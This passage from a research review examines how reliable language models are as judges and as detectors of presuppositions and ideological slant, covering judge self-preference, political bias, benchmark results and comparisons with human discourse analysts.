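A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. This is hard to measure because a model from the judge's own family may deserve its high score. GPT-4o's lead in the table above may come from skill, from matching its own earlier wording, or both. Scores from Anthropic's two Claude judges correlated at more than 0.99 for even-handedness, while scores from Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 correlated at 0.86. A second judge from the same family is therefore a weaker check than one from another company.

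To isolate self-preference, an auditor needs to have every judge grade every model's text, then check whether each judge rates its own model family more highly than the other judges do. Amayuelas and colleagues audited three candidate judges for self-grading bias and chose the one with the least.

Political content can affect even a judge's logic. Gubelmann and Karray (2025), in *Assessing Reliability and Political Bias In LLMs’ Judgements*, tested 16 model configurations on simple inferences in English and German. They wrote logically equivalent pairs in which one conclusion favoured the left and the other the right. An invented pair might be:

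- If rent control keeps families housed, the city should extend it. Rent control keeps families housed. Therefore, the city should extend it.
- If rent control drives builders away, the city should end it. Rent control drives builders away. Therefore, the city should end it.

Both arguments are valid, whether or not the reader accepts their premises. The models were generally unreliable at labelling such inferences. Political bias was widespread, and in English it persisted in every experimental setting. A model that shows political bias in this task is likely to show it too when judging which of two essays is more persuasive.

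Model judges also handle disagreement poorly. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested models on questions with two possible stances and no consensus among people. The models could give nuanced assessments in open-ended answers but tended to take a side when acting as judges or debaters. This is a serious problem for finding contestable presuppositions, because the judge has to recognize that informed people disagree. If it takes a side, it may treat that side's view as fact. Asking the judge who would dispute a statement, and why, might work better than asking whether it is contestable.

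A judge can also miss a slant by rating too much text as neutral. In *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026), models ranged from poor to moderate at rating the political leaning of news. Their main failure was a tendency to place articles too close to the centre. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic used as its judge, performed best. This tendency doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that judges take sides, since a judge may rate an article as neutral because the article's slant matches its own.

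### Assumptions that the judge shares

A judge trained on much the same text as the model under study may share its assumptions. If both treat home ownership as the natural goal of housing policy, for example, the judge will rate an answer that assumes this as clear and balanced. Rerunning the judge or swapping the order of two answers will not expose the problem, because the judge misses the assumption every time.

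The evidence for this problem is indirect, and part of it is that models from different companies lean in similar ways. In a separate analysis that did not use a judge, Amayuelas and colleagues had each model write passages for, against and neutral about every topic, then measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two. On average, a model's pattern across languages and topics correlated at 0.61 with the mean pattern of the other ten. Some of this similarity may come from the prompts, since every model received the same translations.

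People also seem to see slant that model judges do not. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in models' answers on contentious topics. According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), OpenAI's researchers said that the public probably perceives more bias than they had measured. Readers may be imagining some of this bias, or the model judge may be missing wording that readers notice. To find out, researchers would need to have people and model judges rate the same answers.

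The two judges, Claude and GPT-5, agreed with each other more often than human raters did. This may be because they applied the rubric more carefully, or because they shared assumptions that people disagree about.

None of this shows that a judge misses an assumption because the judge shares it. To test this directly, researchers could ask people from several countries and political backgrounds to identify contestable assumptions in text from many models, then sort the assumptions by how many of the models make them. If judges caught 70 percent of the assumptions that only one or two models make, but 30 percent of equally contestable ones that nearly all models make, shared training would be a likely explanation. Testing judges against presuppositions that people have already annotated can reveal some of these misses, but only for assumptions the annotators noticed.

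### Mixed panels of judges

A panel of judges from different companies can reduce errors peculiar to one model. Suppose three judges each miss 30 percent of the assumptions in a text. If their misses are independent, only 2.7 percent of the assumptions will be missed by all three. If they all miss the same ones, the panel will still miss 30 percent.

A majority vote counts an assumption only if at least two judges flag it, so this panel would miss 21.6 percent of assumptions even if its errors were independent. Voting helps remove false alarms, but an auditor who is more worried about omissions should keep everything any judge flags and have a person remove the mistakes.

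Wu's study combined two models, and the results show how much a panel might gain. Under the lenient rule, Qwen 32B found 75 percent of the listed assumptions and DeepSeek found 73 percent. If their misses had been independent, a combined list of everything they found would have covered about 93 percent. The actual combination covered 82 percent. It left out low-confidence items, which may explain part of the shortfall, but the models probably also missed many of the same assumptions. Under the strict rule, the combination's F1 score was 0.662, barely above Qwen's 0.654.

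Judges from different companies may also differ less than they seem to. Amayuelas and colleagues found that the prompting language accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variation in the neutral passages as the choice of model. Giving one judge the rubric in several languages might therefore add more variety than adding another company's model with the same English rubric. This is untested, since their analysis measured how models write, not how they judge.

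When the model judges on a panel disagree about an answer, people should read it. But the judges won't disagree over an assumption they all share, so the auditor should also give people a random sample of the answers that every judge passed. These readers should disagree with one another about the topic. For housing, they might include a landlord, a tenant organizer and someone from a city where most people rent.

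## Tests of models as detectors of presuppositions

Before an auditor relies on a model to find presuppositions, someone has to compare its answers with people's. Tests that use loaded questions can't replace this comparison, because a model that answers a loaded question without objecting might still identify the false assumption if asked.

To find a contestable presupposition in free text, a model has to pick out the relevant passage, state its presupposition, check that the presupposition projects, and decide whether informed readers would dispute it. Most published tests cover one or two of these four steps and give the model the answers to the others.

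### The IMPAQTS corpus

Several tests use expert labels from IMPAQTS, a corpus of 1,500 speeches (about 2.65 million tokens) that 150 Italian politicians gave between 1946 and 2023. Three linguists independently marked passages whose implicit content they considered questionable and not conveyed in good faith. A fourth expert merged their annotations, settled the cases where no two of them agreed, and wrote a comment spelling out each piece of implicit content. The marked content resembles the potentially manipulative presuppositions that Garassino and colleagues counted, but it also includes implicatures, vague expressions and topicalizations (which treat something as already under discussion).

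In one passage, a politician says that Italy does not need another government led by Mario Monti, and that the last thing it needs is another government that is "a slave to the banks". According to the comment, this implies that Monti's government was a slave to the banks. The word "another" presupposes only that some such government has existed, and listeners infer that the speaker means Monti's. Presuppositions and implications often occur together like this, which makes it hard for a model or a person to label them separately.

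### Explaining what a passage implies

*They want to pretend not to understand* (Paci, Panunzi and Pezzelle, 2025) uses 16,890 presuppositions and 14,932 implicatures from IMPAQTS, each with the four sentences before it. In the first test, models read a passage and had to choose which of four expert comments belonged to it. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, chose correctly 70 percent of the time. Three smaller open models scored between 43 and 62 percent, and guessing would give 25 percent.

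A simple program that chose the comment sharing the most wording with the passage scored 64 percent, so many of the wrong comments must have been easy to rule out. For example, one item pairs a passage about free-market politics and the welfare state with a wrong comment about Russia's imperial past. When all four comments shared a topic, GPT-4o-mini's score fell to 65 percent.

Paci and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 91 percent from linguists' judgments, not from the scores of people who took the test. Nine linguists read 126 passages together with the comments and judged whether the text gave enough information to infer the implicit content. With four preceding sentences, they judged that it did in 88 percent of cases, and the researchers added three points for lucky guesses. The linguists often disagreed about how much context a passage needed. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for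 more than two coders, was between 0.23 and 0.41. People who took the test might score above 91 percent because they could rule out unrelated comments even without enough context. They might also score below it because recognizing a good explanation is easier than choosing among four.

The second test was closer to an audit because GPT-4o-mini had to write the explanations itself. It explained 150 passages under each of three prompts: a plain request, a request with four worked examples, and a request with long definitions and an instruction to reason step by step. Linguists compared each explanation with the expert comment, and GPT-4o then made the same comparison with almost identical instructions. The table gives the percentage of explanations that received each verdict under two of the prompts.

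| Verdict | Linguists, plain prompt | GPT-4o, plain prompt | Linguists, step by step | GPT-4o, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totally correct | 21 | 26 | 27 | 31 |
| Correct, but one of several readings offered | 9 | 4 | 15 | 2 |
| Partially correct | 29 | 10 | 25 | 6 |
| Totally wrong | 39 | 60 | 33 | 60 |
| No answer | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the four worked examples, the linguists marked 21 percent totally correct and 38 percent totally wrong. For presuppositions alone, the share marked totally correct rose from 17 percent with the plain prompt to 29 percent with the step-by-step prompt, though each figure is based on only 75 passages.

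An explanation counted as correct only if it matched the expert's comment, even when another reading was sensible. For example, the instructions to the linguists include a speech that lists insecure jobs and poor pensions and calls for Italy to restart. The expert's comment is "Italy is stalled". A model described the speech as a criticism of working conditions and a call for reform, and the instructions class this plausible answer as totally wrong. This scoring rule probably overstates how often GPT-4o-mini misunderstood a speech. But it suits an audit of presuppositions, because "restart" presupposes that Italy has stopped, and the model summarized the speaker's message without mentioning this.

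Only one linguist judged each explanation, so nobody knows how often two linguists would have agreed. GPT-4o marked more explanations totally correct than the linguists did, and also more totally wrong, because it seldom used the verdicts in between. The totals for the plain prompt imply that GPT-4o and the linguists gave different verdicts on at least 26 percent of the explanations. They disagreed this often even though GPT-4o had the expert's comment in every case, which made the task much easier than finding the presupposition itself.

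### Sorting marked passages

Small trained systems have done much better on a simpler task. *IMPOLS at EVALITA 2026* (Gregori, Paci and Saccone, 2026) reports a competition at EVALITA, an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology. The organizers marked a stretch of text in each of 2,637 excerpts from IMPAQTS, and systems had to decide whether that stretch contained questionable implicit content. Two teams trained systems on 1,824 excerpts and tested them on the other 813.

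| System | Approach | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| kenji-endo | A 130-million-parameter language model, built from scratch and then trained on the excerpts | 0.95 |
| RES2 | An existing Italian language model with a small classifier, trained on the excerpts and extra examples from Gemini | 0.91 |
| Baseline | A prompt to Qwen2.5 7B, with no training on the excerpts | 0.46 |

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each category, here "yes" and "no". Tossing a coin would give about 0.50 on this test, so the baseline was no better than chance. It had to judge whether the text contained an implicit meaning that was "not bona fide true", a technical term that its prompt did not explain. The low score is therefore weak evidence about what a larger model could do with a clear definition and examples.

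The task is easier than an audit. The organizers marked the stretch of text to judge, while an auditor's system has to find it among many harmless sentences. About half of the excerpts were positive, but contestable presuppositions are usually much rarer in ordinary text, and that rarity lowers precision. The training and test excerpts also came from the same corpus, with the same annotators, genre and politicians, so a system may have learned patterns specific to Italian politicians or to these annotators and could do much worse on a chatbot's answer about housing.

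The way the stretches were marked may also have helped the systems. Annotators chose the boundaries of the positive stretches to fit the implicit content, but Gregori and colleagues do not explain how the boundaries of the negative ones were chosen. If the two kinds differed in length or starting position, a system could have learned to recognize that difference. A classifier given only the length and position of each stretch would show how well these clues predict the label.

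The two systems had 12 errors in common. In 11 of these, both systems missed implicit content, and nine of the 11 were presuppositions. This suggests that presuppositions are harder to detect than implicatures, since the test set had equal numbers of each. However, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time, and the systems' individual results conflict. Presuppositions accounted for 27 of the 37 errors that the organizers list for RES2, but for only 12 of kenji-endo's 27 errors on excerpts with implicit content. Twelve of RES2's errors involved definite descriptions, the class that includes "the failure of rent control".

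In another of the competition's tasks, systems received excerpts already identified as containing implicit content and had to label that content as an implicature or a presupposition. RES2 scored 0.88, while kenji-endo labelled everything an implicature. An auditor who wants to count presuppositions separately would need a system that can do both tasks.

### Agreement with ordinary readers

IMPAQTS records how linguists interpret a passage, which may differ from what ordinary readers infer from it. In *NOPE*, Parrish, Schuster and colleagues (2021) collected crowd ratings of such inferences for English sentences with ten types of trigger. They extracted 2,482 passages from a corpus of American English, and linguists kept the 1,279 that contained a genuine trigger and could be negated. For each one, they wrote a version with the opposite polarity and a sentence stating the expected presupposition.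 Five people then rated how likely that statement was to be true.

The researchers converted the ratings into three labels: entailment (the statement follows), contradiction (it must be false) and neutral (neither). If a presupposition projects, the label should remain "entailment" when the sentence is negated. The next table shows how often this happened for some triggers.

| Trigger | Invented example | Label unchanged by negation | Entailment lost under negation |
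|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal adverb | Rents rose before the council gave in. | 96.0% | 2.4% |
| Number word | Both plans for the site failed. | 95.0% | 2.5% |
| Cleft sentence | It was regulation that drove builders away. | 88.3% | 9.7% |
| Aspectual verb | The city stopped building homes. | 74.8% | 11.5% |
| Change-of-state verb | The housing market froze. | 73.0% | 21.0% |
| Verb with a clause | The mayor knows that landlords are leaving. | 31.3% | 62.7% |

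The last group includes verbs such as "think" and "say", which linguists do not expect to presuppose anything, so its low figure is partly expected. The 21 percent for change-of-state verbs is more relevant to audits because ChatGPT used this class of trigger most often in its imitations of politicians, although Garassino and colleagues defined the class more broadly. Readers often disagree with textbook accounts of these verbs, so a model that also disagrees is not necessarily wrong.

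*Measuring Bias and Agreement in Large Language Model Presupposition Judgments* (Atwell, Simons and Alikhani, 2025) tests six open models on the NOPE items and two other sets of human judgements. The models are three versions of Llama 3, plus Mistral, Mixtral and Phi 4.

| Dataset | Material | What people judged | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOPE | Sentences with ten types of trigger | Whether the stated presupposition is true | Macro F1 of 0.52 (Mixtral) |
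| CommitmentBank | 1,200 passages of news, fiction and dialogue | How certain the speaker is that an embedded clause is true | Correlation of 0.79 (Llama 3.3) |
| MegaVeridicality | Bare sentences with 517 verbs, such as "Someone thought that a particular thing happened" | Whether the thing happened | Correlation of 0.82 (Llama 3.1) |

Mixtral's macro F1 of 0.52 is not the share of items it got right, because most NOPE items are entailments and macro F1 gives the two rarer labels equal weight with entailment. If 80 of 100 items were entailments, a model that always answered "entailment" would be right 80 percent of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.30. The low scores probably mean that the models missed many of the exceptions, where readers did not make the inference a linguist would expect from the trigger. An auditor needs to catch these exceptions, because a search program can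 already find the triggers.

CommitmentBank also shows why a list of triggers isn't enough to detect presuppositions. In its data, readers took the embedded clause as true more often with some verbs that linguists class as non-factive than with "know". The models agreed with people less closely when the verb was one that linguists class as factive. Most models also did worse on newspaper articles than on fiction or dialogue. Llama 3.1's correlation with human judgments was 0.64 on news and 0.76 on both fiction and dialogue. Chatbot answers about public affairs probably resemble news more than fiction.

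All six models' answers matched people's less closely when the subject of the sentence was female. Llama 3.1's correlation with people's answers was 0.67 for female subjects and 0.74 for male ones, and Mixtral's was 0.45 and 0.72. The female and male sentences were different, so something other than gender could explain the gap. Atwell and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled test with GPT-3 on the bare sentences. With the original subject, "someone", GPT-3's answers had a correlation of 0.43 with people's. The correlation fell to 0.14 with "a man" and 0.10 with "a woman". Most of the drop came from replacing "someone", and the difference between "a man" and "a woman" was small.

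Even a small gap matters when the audit is about gender. Suppose an auditor uses a model to count presuppositions in reference letters for men and women. If the model misses more of them in the women's letters, the auditor will find a difference that does not exist or overlook one that does. To check for this, the auditor can have people label a sample of letters from each group and calculate the model's precision and recall for each. The results for political leaning are weaker. Agreement seemed to vary between left-leaning and right-leaning articles, but there were few of either, and the program that classified them was often wrong.

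### Conditionals and the proviso problem

Presuppositions are harder to interpret in the second half of a conditional. For "If Theo is in a generous mood, he'll bring his wet suit", many formal theories predict only a conditional assumption (if he is in a generous mood, he has a wet suit), but readers infer that he simply has one. Linguists call this mismatch the proviso problem. It matters to audits because the accusation in a sentence can depend on which way it is read. "If the council freezes rents, its war on landlords will drive builders away" may mean that the council is already waging a war on landlords, or that a rent freeze would amount to one.

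*Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of about 8,500 items. In one, the model must decide whether "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife" implies that Theo has a wife. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two older models built for such inference tasks, matched the human answer on all 900 original items. But the human answer was "entailment" every time, so a program that always gave that answer would also have scored 100 percent.

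The researchers then changed the trigger phrase so that the inference no longer held. For example, "If Nadia attends the conference, she'll never watch *Titanic* again" does not imply that Nadia has watched *Star Wars*. Without further training, the four models recognized such changes in only 24 to 52 percent of cases. After training on similar conditionals, all four were right on fewer than 4 percent of the changed items with "again", although Llama 3.2 1B exceeded 80 percent on one group of items with possessives. The models seem to have relied on the trigger's position in the sentence and made little use of its content. All four are very small, so the results mainly show that a test of detection has to include sentences that contain a trigger but lack the presupposition in question.

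A second study, *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), included larger models and measured human judgements in more detail. In it, 120 people and four models rated, from 0 to 7, how likely the presupposed content of 90 conditionals was to be true. The conditionals varied in how relevant the condition was to that content. In "If Jack is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit", the condition is relevant to owning a wetsuit, while in "If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit", it is irrelevant. Half of the participants also received a little background, such as where the person in the sentence came from, and the models answered with and without it.

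| Model | Correlation with people, no background | Correlation with people, background | Share of reasoning checks passed, background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.38 | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.30 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not significant | 0.26 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | not significant | not significant | 63% |

The last column comes from a judge model, Claude Haiku 4, which checked each model's written reasoning against 59 yes-or-no questions based on linguistic theory. Two linguistics students reviewed a sample of 1,992 of the judge's answers. They agreed with each other 89 percent of the time and with the judge 79 percent.

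GPT-5 therefore reasoned most like a linguist but matched ordinary readers least. Azin and colleagues treat its ratings as a weakness. GPT-5 rated both Jack's wetsuit and Sara's 6, and they conclude that it relied on the words "his" and "her" and ignored whether the condition was relevant.

The ratings also allow a more favourable interpretation. According to the theory behind the experiment, readers should take the presupposed content as unconditionally true when the condition is irrelevant to it. Liking coffee can't explain why Sara would have a wetsuit, so readers should infer that she has one whether or not she likes coffee. GPT-5's ratings fit this prediction, averaging 6.5 for irrelevant conditions and 5.8 for relevant ones without background. People gave lower ratings when the condition was irrelevant, perhaps because they were judging how likely someone is to own a wetsuit.

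An auditor who wants to know what a text takes for granted may prefer GPT-5's interpretation to the human ratings. But predicting what readers will believe after reading the text requires the human ratings, and a model that follows linguistic theory may predict those ratings badly.

### Presuppositions of existence

NOPE has no separate category for ordinary definite descriptions such as "the failure of rent control", but the more recent *There is No Spoon* (Wörgötter, Lai and Schuster, 2026) covers them. It tests whether models infer from sentences such as "All unicorns hit the ball" that there was at least one unicorn. The sentences use ten determiners, including "the", "every", "some" and "no", and appear as plain statements, questions, conditionals and statements with "might".

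The researchers had no human ratings for comparison, so they looked for patterns on which linguistic theories agree, such as a stronger commitment to existence with "every" than with "some", and a weaker one in a question than in a plain statement. When prompted without examples, Gemma 3 12B inferred that the unicorns existed in 88 to 95 percent of cases, and the type of sentence made little difference. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 89 percent of plain statements and 59 percent of questions, but did not distinguish consistently between determiners. Versions of both models that the researchers had trained on general inference tasks followed the expected patterns much more closely, even though the training data contained no examples of this kind of presupposition. The models seem to have partly had the ability already, but the prompt did not bring it out reliably.

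A preliminary check showed that the models had a more basic problem recognizing when a sentence leaves a claim open. For example, "The unicorns might hit the ball" leaves open whether they hit it. Prompted without examples, Llama recognized this in only 6 percent of items with "might" and 4.5 percent of questions. Gemma recognized it in 8.5 percent of items with "might" and in none of the questions. Both tended to treat any statement that contained "not" as a contradiction. Training raised their accuracy to at least 95 percent for "might" and to between 62 and 67 percent for questions.

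An auditor might want a model to run the projection test, which relies on constructions such as questions. A model that cannot tell what a question leaves open will give meaningless results. The auditor can check for this with little effort by first giving the model sentences for which the test has an obvious answer.

Wörgötter and colleagues also began some items with a sentence establishing that unicorns were fictional. This made most of the models much less likely to infer that unicorns existed, though Gemma often still did so when it was given no examples. Audits also need to take context into account, because in a paragraph that summarizes a landlords' report, "the failure of rent control" may be the landlords' assumption and not the chatbot's.

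### Newer models and complete texts

The most capable models in these studies are GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, and they were tested only on the 90 conditionals. Most of the others are small or date from 2024 or earlier. No published test of presupposition detection appears to include a frontier model released in 2026, so the scores come from models that an auditor would no longer choose. GPT-4o-mini did better when it reasoned step by step, which is one reason to expect better results from newer models, since many of them do this by default.

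Researchers could repeat most of the tests quickly, because the datasets are public. However, a newer model may have seen the published expert comments during training and could reproduce them from memory. A sample of new speeches, labelled by linguists and kept private until after the test, would avoid this.

A more useful test would give a model complete speeches with nothing marked. The IMPAQTS linguists read whole speeches and marked the questionable passages they found, so the corpus already contains the labels needed to calculate precision and recall for all four steps together, but none of these studies used it that way. People would have to review the model's apparent false alarms before counting them as errors, because some would be passages the linguists had overlooked. An auditor of chatbots would then need to repeat the test on ordinary answers.

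## Analysts and models compared on the same texts

Scoring a model against one expert's labels assumes that another expert would label the texts in much the same way. Linguists have checked this assumption by giving several analysts the same corpus and comparing their reports. More recently, they have also given models texts that people had already analysed.

### Several analysts, one corpus

Marchi and Taylor (2009), in *If on a Winter’s Night Two Researchers…*, used themselves as the test subjects. They had worked together before and had similar methods. Each studied how journalists talk about themselves, each other and their profession, using the same corpus of nearly 23 million words from four British newspapers and two television news services in early 2007. They shared reading material but did not discuss their results while they worked.

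The two researchers differed from the first step, which was choosing words to study. One chose them mainly from frequency lists and keywords, and the other from her own ideas and from books by journalists. Their main conclusions seemed to contradict each other. The first concluded that journalists often talk about themselves, and the second that journalists talk about other newsmakers, usually critically, in phrases such as "sections of the British press".

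On reflection, Marchi and Taylor thought these conclusions might be compatible, because they had partly disagreed about what counts as talking about oneself. A columnist who condemns "the media", for example, is a journalist writing about journalism, but writes as if from outside the profession.

The two researchers also reached some of the same conclusions independently. Both noticed that journalists avoid responsibility for the news by presenting it as something that makes itself, as when a story "hits the headlines". Other findings came from only one researcher because the other had not looked for them. One listed the topics that came up near the word "journalism", such as university training and the future of newspapers. The other studied metaphors and found the press described as hounds and beasts.

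Marchi and Taylor describe their findings without counting them, and they acknowledge that their experiment needed a narrower question and more researchers. For his 2015 experiment, which had both, Paul Baker asked five analysts to study how a corpus of British newspaper articles represented foreign doctors. Their findings varied considerably. Baker concluded that corpus methods do not completely remove an analyst's bias but seem effective at identifying the patterns that most analysts notice.

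In 2016, Baker and Egbert published a larger comparison as a book. Ten experts, each using a different method, studied the same 400,000 words from online question-and-answer forums and asked how the language of the answers differed between India, the Philippines, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the final chapter, *Research synthesis*, Egbert and Baker (2016) sorted the findings into convergent, complementary and dissonant ones. According to their later book, *Using Corpus Methods to Triangulate Linguistic Analysis*, most of the experts made discoveries nobody else made, a smaller number of findings were shared, and a tiny number were contradictory.

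### Findings that only one analyst makes

Baker treats variation between his five analysts as a sign that bias remains, while Baker and Egbert regard their ten reports as largely complementary, with each method revealing some of what the others missed. But each of their analysts used a different method, so their experiment can't show how far ten experts using the same method would have agreed.

Marchi and Taylor warn that two analysts who agree "may be equally wrong", even though their agreement shows that the result is reliable. They also describe a "corroboration drive", analysts' tendency to search for evidence that supports what they have already found. Two analysts with the same training may start from the same idea and then both find support for it.

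An auditor needs to know whether other analysts rejected a finding or never considered it. Suppose one analyst reports that a chatbot treats home ownership as the goal of housing policy, and a second analyst's report doesn't mention ownership. The second analyst may have seen the pattern and judged it harmless, or may have been studying verb choice and not looked for it. To find out, the analysts can exchange lists in a second round and check each other's findings against the corpus. Findings that hold up are complementary, and the auditor can report the rest as disputed.

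The overlap between two analysts' lists also gives a rough estimate of how many assumptions both missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If one analyst finds 20 assumptions, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the analysts found 25, so about five remain. The calculation treats the two analysts' findings as independent. Analysts with similar backgrounds notice similar things, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

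### ChatGPT repeats three published analyses

In the best-known early test of a model as a discourse analyst, Curry, Baker and Brookes had ChatGPT, running GPT-4 at its default settings, repeat parts of three published studies and compared the results with the originals (*Generative AI for corpus approaches to discourse studies*, 2024). The results are now mainly of historical interest, but the kinds of mistakes ChatGPT made are still worth checking for.

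The first task was to group 72 keywords from an online support group for people with diabulimia, an eating disorder in which people with diabetes take less insulin to lose weight. ChatGPT produced 10 categories and the original analysts 11, and several pairs matched closely. Most differences concerned words that had a special meaning in the support group. For example, members used "problem" as a euphemism for diabulimia, so the analysts put it in the category for the disorder, but ChatGPT put it under emotional and psychological aspects. However, the analysts had read the posts, while ChatGPT had only the list of words and a mention of the topic.

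The second task used 106 concordance lines for the word "homosexuals", from British newspaper articles about Islam and Muslims. The original analyst had found eight lines that linked homosexuality to Islam. In one of these, homosexuals "have been buried alive under walls", which the analyst recognized as a Taliban practice. ChatGPT selected seven lines, none of which were among the eight. One was about the length of homosexuals' index fingers. Only one contained the word "Islam", in the phrase "Shah and Islam", apparently the name of an asylum case.

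A random pick of seven lines would miss all eight about 57 percent of the time, so ChatGPT's selection is no evidence that it did better than chance. When the researchers asked it to try again, it returned five lines, four of them new, and then described all five as not directly related to Islam. It also changed a word in one of the lines it quoted.

In the third task, ChatGPT had to find the direct and indirect questions in five extracts from economics articles. The original study had identified 47. ChatGPT listed 42, of which 28 matched, so its recall was 60 percent and its precision 67 percent. It found only one of the six indirect questions. Eight of the items it listed were not in the extracts. In one case, it had turned a statement into a question by adding "true?" to the end.

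ChatGPT also had to classify the questions it found. Of the 28 matching questions, it correctly labelled the grammatical form of 24 but the function of only 5. Discourse analysts care most about function, because it concerns why a writer asks the question. The studies of political speeches found a similar gap between triggers and functions, and human coders there also agreed less about function.

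An auditor can easily catch invented quotations by having a program search the original text for every passage the model quotes. Removing the eight invented questions would have raised ChatGPT's precision to 82 percent but left its recall at 60 percent, because this check cannot find questions the model overlooked.

### Better prompts and more context

Li and Wang (2024), in *TACOMORE*, argued that earlier tests had given models vague instructions and too little context. They proposed prompts with five parts: a role, a task definition, a list of steps, context and an output format. They tested these prompts on abstracts of COVID-19 research articles, and two experts scored the models' work from 1 to 5 on accuracy, ethicality (which includes not inventing or omitting data), reasoning and reproducibility.

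In one experiment, Li and Wang had Gemini 1.5 Pro group 83 keywords into themes, adding the parts of the prompt one at a time. Totals could range from 4 to 20.

| Prompt | Total score |
|---|---|
| Basic request | 5 |
| With a role | 7 |
| With a role and task definition | 8.5 |
| With steps as well | 11 |
| With concordance lines as well | 13 |
| With an output format as well | 16 |

Li and Wang added the parts in only one order, so the table doesn't show what each part would contribute by itself. The largest gains came when they added the steps and the output format. Before they specified a format, the model left out some keywords.

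A second task was closer to an audit of values. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro read 20 concordance lines containing "China virus" or "Chinese virus", along with the original abstracts, and judged whether each author's use of the phrase was biased. Both scored 17 out of 20. But the prompt included an explanation of why the expression is considered biased, so the models did not have to discover that the wording was contestable, which is the harder part of an audit.

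Both models gave unstable answers about a line that mentioned "the 2019 China virus diagnosis clinical guide". The phrase may refer to someone else's document, in which case the writer was only repeating its wording. Li and Wang excluded the line from scoring because it was confusing. An auditor would have to decide such cases.

The two experts gave very similar scores (Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can account for how far apart scores are, was 0.93). However, they were scoring finished work, and Li and Wang had no independent human analysis of the same material to compare it with. Even with the full prompt, the models slightly misquoted the corpus in a task on collocates.

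In other studies, a model applies categories that people have already defined. According to Lee's review, models did this almost as well as human annotators for features such as apologies, but made more mistakes when a word could have several functions. The review also cites Gillings and Jaworska's 2025 comparison of how humans and machines identify the topics of a discourse, and describes the accuracy of such open-ended analyses as varied.

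### Three analysts and two models on thirty articles

Cristiano and Giovannetti (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Support Critical Discourse Analysis?*, used three analysts with experience in the field, because comparing a model with only one can't show whether a disagreement is the model's mistake or a point on which analysts also differ. The study used 30 opinion articles about the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and its aftermath, from *The Jerusalem Post*, *The Electronic Intifada* and *The Washington Post*. The analysts read the articles in random order without being told where each had appeared, and answered eight multiple-choice questions about each one.

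GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, answered the same questions five times per article, in a new chat each time. Cristiano and Giovannetti compared each model's most common answer with the answer most of the analysts gave. The table also shows how often the average analyst matched the majority.

| Question about the article | Kappa among analysts | Average analyst matched majority | GPT-4o matched majority | Llama 4 matched majority |
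|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much of it describes the attack? | 0.28 | 76% | 80% | 60% |
| Is the description positive, negative or neutral? | 0.69 | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| Who is the main agent? | 0.41 | 81% | 83% | 70% |
| Who is the main target? | 0.36 | 84% | 83% | 40% |
| What is the headline's function? | 0.61 | 89% | 97% | 70% |
| How many negatively loaded terms are there? | −0.02 | 69% | 73% | 73% |
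| How many euphemisms are there? | 0.15 | 77% | 67% | 50% |
| Which group does it dehumanize? | 0.29 | 77% | 73% | 60% |

GPT-4o did best on the headline and the overall description of the attack, and worst on euphemisms. The analysts also agreed most on the first two. Cristiano and Giovannetti conclude that models handle the broad content of an article better than the small wording choices that often convey ideology. The GPT-4o results fit this view, but each percentage is imprecise because there were only 30 articles. A score of 73 percent, for example, has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 56 to 86 percent.

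The models' explanations show some of what went wrong. Both models classified "mass slaughter" and "carnage" as euphemisms, although these are blunt terms for killing. In an article from *The Electronic Intifada*, both named the Israeli military as the dehumanized group. GPT-4o cited phrases such as "Zionist aggression", which condemn the military's conduct but don't deny that soldiers are human.

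The models also tended to attribute dehumanizing language in quotations to the article itself until the researchers told them to consider the writer's own opinion. One article, for example, reported that Israel's defence minister had referred to "human animals". An audit prompt needs the same instruction, or the model judging the text may attribute views to a chatbot that the chatbot only reports.

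Two analysts could choose the same multiple-choice answer without having marked the same phrases. One option for euphemisms was "between 1 and 10", so two analysts who each found five would both choose it, even if none of their phrases matched. These scores therefore don't measure how often a model would mark the same passages as an analyst.

### Near-total agreement and a kappa of zero

GPT-4o's answers about negatively loaded terms are an extreme case of a dominant answer lowering kappa. The question had three options: no terms, one to five, and more than five. On average, 98.7 percent of GPT-4o's answers about an article were the same from run to run, but its kappa was −0.014.

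With 30 articles and five runs, there were 150 answers. The published figures correspond to 148 answers choosing one option and two choosing another, with those two in different articles. In 28 articles, all five runs agreed. In each of the other two, four runs agreed and one differed, so 6 of the 10 possible pairs of runs matched. Observed and expected agreement are then:

pₒ = (28 × 1 + 2 × 0.6) / 30 = 0.97333

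pₑ = (148/150)² + (2/150)² = 0.97369

κ = (0.97333 − 0.97369) / (1 − 0.97369) ≈ −0.014

Nearly every answer was the same, so any two picked at random from the whole set would also match about 97 percent of the time. The runs agreed almost perfectly, but GPT-4o's answers did not depend on the article, so this agreement counts as chance in the kappa calculation.

GPT-4o's most common answer was the same for all 30 articles. It scored 73 percent because the majority of analysts had chosen that answer for 22 of them. A program that always gave that answer, without reading the articles, would have scored the same.

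Llama 4 also scored 73 percent on this question, the same as GPT-4o, but its kappa between runs was 0.64. Its runs agreed slightly less often than GPT-4o's, but its answers varied from one article to another in a consistent way, a difference that the accuracy scores don't show.

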